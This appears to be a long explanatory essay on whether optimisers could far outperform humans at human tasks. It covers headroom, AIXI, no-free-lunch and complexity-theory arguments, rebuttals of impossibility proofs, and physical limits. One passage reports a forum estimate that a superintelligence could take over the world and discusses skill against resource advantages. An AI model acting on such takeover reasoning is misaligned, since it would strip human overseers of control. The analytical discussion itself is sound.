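# Could optimisers be far better than humans at human tasks? The case without a proof, and the evidence from games, optimisation and planning

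## The claim and the terms it uses

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that machines could be far better than people at the tasks people face, from planning a delivery round to running a company. Programs already outplay every human at chess, but most human tasks are larger in scope and, unlike chess, involve hidden information. Nobody has proved or disproved that machines could be far better than people across such tasks, so we have to rely on evidence from brains and computer hardware, from games and optimisation problems, and from attempts to plan, forecast and persuade.

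People who argue about the assumption often mean different things by it, from a program that excels at a single task to a machine that outdoes whole research institutes at nearly everything. The terms need some care because evidence for the weaker claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the stronger one.

### Optimisers and problem spaces

An optimiser is a process that searches among possible options for those that score well on a goal. AI safety researchers often use a narrower definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for a system that searches internally, through possible outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The learning algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training fit this definition, because they search through possible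 parameter settings. The paper leaves open whether the trained network is itself an optimiser. A claim about performance does not depend on the answer, because if a network plans good delivery rounds, then training and the network together make up a process that found them.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives a simpler, mathematical version. There is a finite set X of points to try and an unknown function f that assigns each point a score. An optimiser is a rule that takes the points tried so far and their scores, (x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₙ, f(xₙ)), and returns an untried point to try next. Its performance is an average over some distribution of functions f, so the same rule can do well on one distribution and badly on another. The rule doesn't have to be clever. A rule that tries the points in alphabetical order is an optimiser, and so is a person choosing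 points by hand.

An optimiser searches a set of options called a problem space. The term comes from the work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in the 1950s began to write programs that solved problems the way people seemed to. The university course text *Problem solving* describes a problem space as having an initial state, a goal state, and a set of operators, which are the actions that lead from one state to another.

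Suppose a driver has one van and twenty parcels to deliver to twenty addresses. A state is the van's position together with the parcels still on board. An action is a drive to one of the remaining addresses, and the goal is to return the empty van to the depot in as little time as possible. Twenty addresses allow 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. Drivers search selectively instead of checking every order, and Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, regard selective search as central to human thinking. Their early program, the Logic Theorist, found its harder proofs in symbolic logic by examining about fifty branches, while a brute-force search would have had to check a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long.

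People also search under tight limits. According to Simon and Newell, a human solver works one step at a time, holds about seven symbols in short-term memory and needs five to ten seconds to commit one symbol to long-term memory. They add that a system without those limits might look for solutions in quite different ways.

They distinguish the task environment, which is the task as an observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is the solver's own representation of the task. Despite its name, the "human problem space" is close to the task environment. It means the tasks people face, with the information, time and means of action that those tasks allow. An optimiser may represent the delivery round in any way, but it gets the same map, the same ten minutes before departure and the same van as the driver. A program given a helicopter, or the locations of the day's accidents in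 advance, would finish sooner without being any better at the driver's task.

### Better than whom, and in what way

Superhuman means better than the best humans at a task. The word is also used in a weaker sense, to mean better than a typical person, which can be a very low bar. A route planner that beats a newcomer to the town may still lose to a dispatcher with twenty years' experience. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, points out that on most tasks some people perform at the very bottom of the possible range. It also notes that there is no good overall measure for comparing minds across tasks.

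Even "the best humans" can mean the best individual or the best team with its tools, and these are very different standards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, sets an unusually high bar. It uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" only for one that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work would total at least a hundred thousand years of labour.

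The claim specifies a date because people acquire better tools, which improve human performance over time. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task. Grace (2022) makes a related point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that AI threatens human survival. An AI system that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. A comparison with a team therefore has to list the team's tools. If these include the optimiser being tested, it can never beat the team, because the team can always copy its answer. The human or program that a result is compared with is called the baseline, and a result is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

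Genewein and colleagues combine breadth, quality and speed in one definition. This suits their purpose of describing a clear step beyond human level, but a system could be far better than any individual at a thousand tasks and still not meet the definition, solely because it lacks breadth.

Speed should be considered separately from quality. AI Impacts (2022) mentions choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number as tasks in which people already get most of the possible value. A machine could do them faster or more cheaply, but hardly any better. The value of a faster answer depends on the task. Finishing the same delivery plan ten minutes earlier may be worth nothing if the van leaves at eight anyway. Grace expects large gains from speed where doing a task twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time is the bottleneck. She gives medicine as a field where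 thinking is not the main bottleneck.

"Far better" also needs a scale. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes one based on rarity. List all possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one achieved, and take the logarithm:

bits of optimisation = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If only one in a million delivery orders is at least as good as the one chosen, the chosen order scores about 20 bits. The single best order for twenty addresses scores 61 bits, which is the maximum. *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter there gives the example of a task where half of all solutions already have 99 per cent of the possible value. One bit of search is enough to find one of them, and a hundred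 further bits add almost nothing. This seems to rule out bits as a measure of usefulness. "Far better" should instead refer to the task's own score, such as minutes on the road or games won, within a stated time budget, because no method could beat exhaustive search if time were unlimited.

### Three claims of different reach

The *narrow claim* is that for some tasks, optimisers far better than the best humans can exist. The *broad claim* is that the same holds for a large share of the tasks that matter to people. The *single-system claim* is that one system could be far better than the best humans at most of those tasks. The single-system claim implies the broad claim, which implies the narrow claim, but the reverse implications do not hold.

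The narrow claim could hold while the broad claim fails. Genewein and colleagues give AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples of systems that are superhuman in a single domain. Grace sketches a world in which most other tasks are like choosing lunch. Much better commercial decisions bring in only a little extra, because most products already deliver much of what they could. Superb machine prosecutors face superb machine defence lawyers, and the courts carry on as before. AlphaGo would play just as well in that world, so getting from its victories to the broad claim requires an argument for transfer, which means that a result from one domain carries over to another.

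The broad claim could also hold without the single-system claim, if thousands of specialised optimisers each handled one kind of task. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a *set* of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some. Humans are already in this position, since no single brain performs every task as well as the best brain for that task, but the population as a whole does. If one brain had room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine able to do any career would have to store far more than a brain, and might cost more to run.

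The single-system claim goes beyond the broad claim when a task calls for several skills at once, such as a plan that depends on chemistry, contract law and shipping schedules. A thousand specialists wired together could arguably count as one system, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. But if the system merely passes each request to the right specialist, grouping the specialists adds nothing of substance to the broad claim.

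"A large share of the tasks that matter" is the vaguest phrase in these definitions. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as their reference point. This theoretical measure averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle represent, giving more weight to simpler tasks. They mention that one could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest. But simplicity is a poor guide to importance, and the share would differ depending on whether tasks were weighted by hours worked, money or lives saved. People who agree about what machines can do could therefore disagree about the broad claim because they weight tasks differently.

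### Headroom

All three claims assume that it is possible to exceed the best human performance. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to illustrate how much headroom varies between tasks.

In tic-tac-toe, there is no room to do better than humans. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, and no intelligence can improve on that against a careful opponent. In chess, the best program has been better than the best human since 1997, so the best human play must be some way below perfect, though how far below has to be measured. In pinball, planning fails after a few bounces. The ball's motion is chaotic, so tiny uncertainties about its position grow until they swamp the prediction, for a machine as much as for a person.

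Pinball shows why the definition refers to the best performance *possible*. No player can foresee every bounce, so the gap between people and a player who could is not headroom. Some headroom remains, because a machine could play better than people without that foresight, by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it stays out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

Grace also considers tasks other than games. She expects little headroom where people are already close to a known optimum, where they already get most of the value (she estimates that forks are 95 per cent as good as they can be), or where better performance quickly becomes impossible to compute or predict. She expects a lot where people use clumsy methods, such as multiplying large numbers in their heads. Contests are hard to classify because there is headroom in the sense that a better player can keep winning against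 people, but the total prize in a zero-sum contest never grows.

Headroom alone does not establish even the narrow claim, because a better answer may exist that no feasible search would find. AI Impacts therefore asks both how far skill can improve and how much additional intelligence each further step requires. Nobody seems to have good numbers for the second question across human tasks. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, "but it isn't obvious". AI Impacts also thinks the headroom is substantial, but says it has not seen a careful accounting.

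### What the claims leave out

None of the three claims is a prediction about when such optimisers will arrive or whether anyone will build them. Something can be physically possible without being feasible. AI Impacts gives the example of the water in Niagara Falls over the past ten minutes. That exact configuration is possible, since it happened, but recreating it deliberately may never be feasible. AI Impacts argues on the same page that superhuman AI does not face this kind of obstacle, but that does not follow from physical possibility alone.

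The claims also don't cover goals, beyond the score that defines the task. For Grace, whether highly capable systems will pursue aims of their own is a separate question, and whether those aims would be bad for people is another. She says that a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game has no reason to spend time on the clock gathering resources for better chess later. Similarly, an optimiser can plan delivery rounds far better than any dispatcher without having any goal beyond a shorter round.

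Skill alone also does not determine who wins. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I'm sceptical of foom* (foom is slang for a very rapid rise in AI capability), one participant asks whether any chess program could beat an average player who starts with an extra queen, or with two. For one queen the answer may well be yes, but even perfect play loses to an opponent with enough extra pieces. Another participant, who agrees with much of the sceptical case, still gives at least a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could take over the world if it stood twelve standard deviations above people in every relevant domain. The two can agree entirely about headroom, but they differ over how far greater skill can make up for an opponent's advantage in resources.

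Calling one of the three claims plausible without a proof means that the observations so far are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example of why both likelihoods matter. A result so good that chance would produce it only once in 1,024 tries looks like the work of an optimiser, but it is evidence against one if every optimiser that might be present would have done enormously better. A chess program's win over the world champion is about as likely whether the broad claim is true or false, so it is weak evidence either way. It would be more informative to check, across many unrelated tasks, whether programs stall just above the best human score or keep improving.

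## Why there is no proof for or against

To prove the broad claim, someone would have to give mathematical definitions of the tasks people face, state how well the best humans do at each one, and describe a buildable system that provably does far better on a large share of them. A disproof would need the same definitions and human scores, along with a proof that no buildable system can do much better than the best humans on most of the tasks. Computers have worked out what perfect play achieves in a few solved games, such as draughts, so we can compare human players with the best possible result, but that result is known for hardly any other human task.

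The delivery round can only partly be stated as a mathematical problem. If the map and driving times are fixed, finding the quickest route through twenty addresses is a mathematical problem. But a real round also involves roadworks, customers who are out and parcels loaded in the wrong order, and nobody has written down how likely each of these is. Running a company is even harder to state mathematically, because people don't agree on what would count as doing it perfectly.

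Human performance is a different kind of obstacle to a proof, because it has to be measured. How well the best dispatcher plans, for example, cannot be derived mathematically, and it changes with training and tools. At best, one could combine a theorem with a great many measurements.

Most of this does not apply to the narrow claim, because one example is enough to prove it, and a pocket calculator multiplying large numbers is arguably such an example. The formal results that people cite for or against superhuman machines mostly concern the broad claim and the single-system claim.

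### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score

The closest thing to a proof for the claim concerns AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. He and Shane Legg later based the Legg–Hutter score on it, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence.

The setting is very general. At each step an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In the delivery round, the action might be a drive to the next address, the observation a closed road, and the reward a number that is higher the sooner the van gets home. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

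Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action.
- E is the set of all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate. Rewards are on a scale that keeps the total in any environment between 0 and 1.
- V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. It is an expectation because an environment may involve chance.
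- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If only three environments existed, and their shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in these environments would score 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6, and no agent could score more than 0.875.

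AIXI is the agent with the highest possible average score across all computable environments, weighted by how probable each one is at the start. It treats every such environment as a hypothesis about the world, with simpler ones more probable, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected reward across the remaining hypotheses, takes the first step, and repeats the calculation. It needs no special rule for exploring, because it explores whenever the information should raise its later rewards. As Genewein and colleagues explain, a more specialised program may beat it on a particular task, but no agent has a higher weighted average.

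This looks close to the single-system claim, because it concerns one agent that no other agent can beat across all computable tasks taken together. But nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program that simulates an environment requires knowing which candidate programs ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in score.

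AIXI's maximum score doesn't show how far below it humans are. The theorem implies only that no agent, whether a human or a thermostat, scores higher than AIXI. Suppose the maximum were 0.9 and the best human team scored 0.3. The theorem would hold whether the best buildable machine scored 0.31 or 0.89, but the broad claim would probably be false in the first case and true in the second. Nobody can compute a human's score either, because K is uncomputable.

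Knowing the scores might not help much. A program that simulates the delivery round on a real street map could easily be a million bits long. An agent that failed this round completely would lose at most 2^(−1,000,000) from its score, a number with about 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. The weights also depend on the reference computer, since a computer with the town's street map built in would need a much shorter program for the round and so give it more weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this choice can change an agent's score drastically, and that AIXI behaves very badly for some reference computers. Restricting the score strictly to tasks of human interest would help, but Genewein and colleagues point out that it would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

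### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sceptics about general-purpose optimisers sometimes cite *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997). It proves that any two rules for choosing which untried point to try next perform equally well on average over all functions that assign scores to a finite set of points. This holds for every measure of performance that depends only on the scores found.

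The smallest interesting case has two points, a and b, and two possible scores, 0 and 1. There are four functions.

| Function | Score of a | Score of b | Score after one try, starting with a | Score after one try, starting with b | Best score after two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

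Starting with a is better on f₃, starting with b is better on f₂, and the two differences cancel out. Suppose a rule tries a first and finds a score of 1. Only f₃ and f₄ fit that score, and b scores 0 on one and 1 on the other, so the result gives no information about b. The same is true with a million points. When every function counts equally, the scores found so far give no information about the untried points, so no rule can use them to search better.

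The result no longer holds once some functions are sufficiently more likely than others. If f₂ has probability 1/2 and the other three have probability 1/6 each, starting with b scores 2/3 on average, while starting with a scores 1/3. Wolpert and Macready accept this, and say that a method does well to the extent that it matches the distribution of problems it faces. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* shows that giving simpler functions more weight is enough to make some rules better than others, and bounds the size of the advantage.

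Almost all the functions in the uniform average look like noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of a thousand points, and fewer than one in a thousand of them can be described in even ten fewer bits than the full list of scores. In a delivery round, by contrast, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the length by a few minutes, so a good round is a sensible place to look for a better one.

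The theorem also applies to people. If human tasks were a uniform sample of all functions, a dispatcher with twenty years' experience would do no better than someone who ordered the stops alphabetically. She does do better, so the tasks have structure, and a machine can use structure too. The theorem does establish that an optimiser needs assumptions that fit its tasks. This bears on the single-system claim, which requires either that human tasks share a lot of structure or that one system can hold many different sets of assumptions. The theorem doesn't show whether either is true.

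### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round of under four hours?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a round can check it by adding up its driving times. Finding the quickest round is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists whether P equals NP as an unsolved problem.

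Critics of forecasts about superintelligence, among them the technologist Ramez Naam, have used these ideas to argue that machines can't get very far ahead of people. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer, reconstructs the argument in order to attack it. In outline:

1. The tasks that matter to people include many NP-hard problems, such as routing, scheduling and planning.
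2. Solving an NP-hard problem takes time that grows exponentially with its size.
3. More computing therefore buys only slightly larger solvable problems.
4. Slightly larger problems bring only slightly larger rewards.

The satisfiability problem has n on/off switches and a list of rules such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off", and the task is to find a setting of the switches that obeys every rule. There are 2ⁿ settings, so if a computer that tries them one by one becomes a thousand times faster, it can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

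**Human tasks include NP-hard problems.** But NP-hardness describes a general problem, including its worst instances, and people only face particular instances. Gwern cites a program by Jussi Rintanen (2012) that turns planning problems into on/off switches and rules for setting them. One benchmark problem about satellites had 19.89 million switches and 69.99 million rules. The number of possible settings has about six million digits, yet the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single choice.

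People also rarely need the exact optimum. Gwern mentions a route through 1,904,711 places around the world, found in 2007, that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. But some problems are hard even to approximate. If every rule mentions three different switches, tossing a coin for each switch satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad, 2001) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when some setting satisfies all the rules, though this too is a worst-case result.

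Worst cases do arise when an opponent chooses the instance. Cipher designers try to make every message hard to decode without the key, and skill at search may not help much against a good cipher. Gwern observes that real attackers mostly avoid the problem by stealing the key, tampering with the computer while it is being shipped, or reading the message before it is encrypted. A hard mathematical problem limits performance on a task only if the task can't be done without solving it.

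Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems need exponential time, and "exponential" covers a very wide range of running times. Checking every order of twenty addresses at a billion a second would take 77 years. A method that Held and Karp published in 1962 finds the exact answer by building up the best round from the best partial rounds. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, which for twenty addresses is about 420 million, or less than half a second at the same speed. For satisfiability with at most three switches per rule, the best methods take about 1.31ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, ignoring smaller factors. At the same speed, a problem with a hundred switches would take several minutes instead of tens of trillions of years. All of these methods are exponential, so knowing that a method is exponential isn't enough to tell which delivery rounds or puzzles it can solve in practice.

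**More computing helps little.** The argument is strongest here, because extra speed brings steeply diminishing returns in exhaustive search. But the broad claim compares machines with people, and people face the same limit. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that a proof of P ≠ NP would imply nothing about differences between humans and machines. To outdo people, machines would need only rules of thumb that are better than the ones evolution gave us, even if still imperfect.

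The largest problem that can be solved in a given time can also differ greatly between a person and a computer. Suppose both can only try settings of a row of on-off switches one at a time. In ten minutes, a person trying one setting a second gets through 600, enough to cover every setting of nine switches. A computer trying a billion a second can cover 39 switches. A computer a thousand times faster still would reach only 49, as the argument predicts, but the first computer can still handle 30 more switches than the person.

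Naam applies the same reasoning to the design of AI, assuming that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one with only √2, or about 1.41, times the team's intelligence, which is about 70 per cent of its own. Gwern objects that the system could do better by copying itself. The calculation also holds computing resources fixed, although a capable system could acquire more. Even if Naam's assumption were true, it would matter more for how fast AI improves itself than for how good it could eventually be at a delivery round.

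**Wherever people compete, solving slightly larger problems can bring much larger rewards.** Gwern gives the example of shipping companies, whose profits are a few per cent of revenue, so removing the last one or two per cent of waste from their routes would be a major advantage over rivals. Small advantages also accumulate. The best chess program of 2016 had a rating that implied it would score 94 per cent of the points, on average, against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game were a win or a loss with that probability, the program would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Whether such a program counts as "far better" therefore depends on how the task is scored. For example, a planner that saves one per cent of driving time is barely better at driving rounds but may be far better at winning contracts.

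This shows only that complexity classes don't settle whether the broad claim is true. Gwern concludes that anyone who wanted to establish a limit of this kind would have to trace how computing and data turn into performance across a range of tasks, and how that performance turns into results in the world.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a precise form of the assumption that hard problems need exponential time. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some fixed ε > 0 such that no method solves 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three switches in each rule, in 2^(εn) steps, where n is the number of switches. Roughly, any method must exhaustively try the settings of a fixed fraction of the switches. Hundreds of papers rely on this hypothesis.

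In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by their AI systems, that would make the hypothesis false. Both algorithms run in at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) steps,

where C is a constant. The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains how one version of OpenAI's method works. If a hundred switches fall into two groups of fifty and no rule links the groups, one can count the valid settings of each group separately and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the method constructs a family of altered puzzles whose counts all lie on a single curve. Some of these altered puzzles do nearly split. The method computes enough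 of the curve to work back to the count for the original puzzle.

Genewein and colleagues call the results "candidate refutations", which is reasonable caution, although the evidence for them is now fairly strong. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that both companies had published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the weaker bound would still refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent examination. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they also warned against taking their involvement as certification.

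Specialists writing in November differed on whether to treat the hypothesis as refuted. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) do so in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still writes "if the reported bounds hold". In early December, Eurasia Review still described the results as claims. The hypothesis is probably false, but reviewers have not yet declared it false.

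A refutation would make little difference to anyone with a puzzle to solve. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C is 2, the general bound beats trying every setting only when there are more than about 10³² switches, and if C is 3, only above about 10¹²⁶. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, they also extracted the constants from the proof itself. They found that the guaranteed running time beats trying everything only if the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which would make the puzzle too large for anyone to write down. The complexity argument calls for the same caution, because it takes statements about how the required computation grows as problems become infinitely large and applies them to problems of ordinary size.

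The argument still holds without the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out any method that solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not that fast. Brunner and colleagues show that most of the lower bounds derived from the stronger hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with a tiny loss in the exponent. For the shortest route through n points on a flat plane, the old bound ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √n, and the new one rules out n^(1/2−ε). The running time would therefore still grow faster than any polynomial.

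A proof that P ≠ NP would support this weaker version of the premise, at least by ruling out polynomial-time methods. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) stresses that this doesn't imply P ≠ NP, but reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Even that proof wouldn't answer the objections about typical cases, approximation and human limits.

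### Claimed proofs that machines cannot match people

Some authors claim to have proved that human-level AI is impossible or out of reach. If they were right, the single-system claim would be hard to defend, so it matters what their arguments assume.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She has ideal conditions and can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with the ways a person might act in it. From these she has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a human in new situations, even if only somewhat more often than chance. They prove that a feasible method for this task would also give a feasible randomised method for NP-hard problems. Most computer scientists think no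 such method exists, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues in reply that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The hardness comes from allowing the learner to face any distribution, including one constructed to hide a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the built-in tendencies that make a given learning system better at some patterns than at others.

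The proof therefore depends on the assumption that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. Language models already predict human text far better than chance, which makes the assumption look doubtful, though it doesn't strictly contradict a theorem about ever larger inputs. The theorem is also about imitation, so even a flawless proof that nobody can learn to copy people would leave the broad claim open. A route planner can save an hour on a round without ever behaving like a dispatcher, and programs have learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing any human games.

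Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue differently in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run. Complex systems in their sense keep changing, depend on their surroundings and never settle into stable statistical patterns, so no sample of their past behaviour is representative of their future behaviour. Conversation is one of their main examples. They accept that machines can excel in narrow settings with fixed rules, so they do not dispute the narrow claim.

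Their argument assumes that matching human intelligence requires an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces it. This is false in the settings where machines already beat people. A chess program, for example, contains no model of a grandmaster's brain. Business and politics are more complex than chess, but a machine wouldn't need an adequate model of them to beat people. People manage with partial models, and an optimiser with somewhat better ones would outperform them. To work, the argument would have to show that human brains can do something in complex environments that no computation can approximate well enough, and difficulties with modelling don't show that.

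An older argument tries to identify something of this kind. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, while a machine running the formal system can't prove it, so the mind is not a machine. This assumes that the mathematicians can tell that the system is consistent. There is no reason to think that they could do so for a system complicated enough to describe all of a person's mathematical ability. Penrose suggested that the brain might rely on physics that no computer can simulate, and Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal as a dissent from the widely accepted view that computers can simulate every physical process. Even on Penrose's view, it is unclear why a dispatcher would need such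 physics to plan a delivery round.

### Physical and logical limits

Some limits on machines are beyond reasonable dispute. Genewein and colleagues group them into fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity theory and logic.

Physics limits computation. No signal travels faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so a 20-watt device could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at around 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold.

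These ceilings are so high that they matter mainly for exhaustive search. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for ten billion years, would process about 2.5 × 10⁹² bits, which is not enough to try every combination of 310 on/off switches. Yet Rintanen's program found a valid setting of nearly 20 million switches in about 15 seconds, because it didn't have to try every combination.

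Real time is more of a constraint in practice. An experiment that nobody can simulate accurately enough has to be run in real time, so a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years for any optimiser. Manipulating matter also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically out of reach. Measurements have finite precision, which limits what anyone can know and provably limits prediction in chaotic systems. All of these limits lower the best possible performance on a task, so they reduce headroom. But they restrict people too, and they don't by themselves show how close people already are to the best possible performance.

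The limits from logic are similar. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A careful programmer or a machine can often determine this for a particular program, but neither can do it for all of them.

Genewein and colleagues concede that their list rarely settles whether a concrete capability is possible. Their examples are "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. For ageing, no principle on the list sets a minimum rate at which human bodies must deteriorate. But finding out which treatments work takes trials on living people in real time. A better optimiser might need far fewer trials than medical researchers do now, or only slightly fewer, and no known theorem determines which.

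## What brains, evolution and computer hardware suggest

The usual argument that machines could be far better than people is informal and has three premises.

1. Brains solve the problems that people face, so a physical system can solve them.
2. Nothing marks the human brain as the best possible problem solver, and evolution shaped it under constraints that have little to do with solving problems.
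3. Machines escape some of these constraints, because they can be faster and larger than brains and can copy what they have learned.

AI Impacts (2022) uses a version of this argument to conclude that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible. The premises do not establish how much better machines could be, or at which tasks.

### Brains as proof of possibility

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, so a small, low-powered object can plan delivery rounds, prove theorems or run a company. Because no single brain does all three well, AI Impacts bases its case on the whole human population. It counts only the labour of the person doing a task as the cost of that task, because everyone else's upkeep is spread over other work. On this accounting, the population shows that a physical system can do each task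 as well as the best person, for the cost of that person's time.

That proves only that brains can match human performance. People make new brains by having children, but AI Impacts accepts that this doesn't show they can build anything else that works as well. In 2022 it pointed to programs that recognised images and wrote human-like text as a sign that machines could match brains by roughly similar means. The evidence is stronger now. Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, and mention a 2026 project in which AI translated some 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

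### Constraints on evolution

The human body limited how large the brain could become as it evolved. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025, gives the birth canal as an example. A baby's head has to pass through it, and a much wider canal would make it hard to walk upright, so the canal held back the growth of the brain. Energy was another constraint. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to *Energy efficiency and coding of neural network*. Our ancestors had to get that energy from food, even in bad years. By contrast, an AI company that wants ten times as much computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips.

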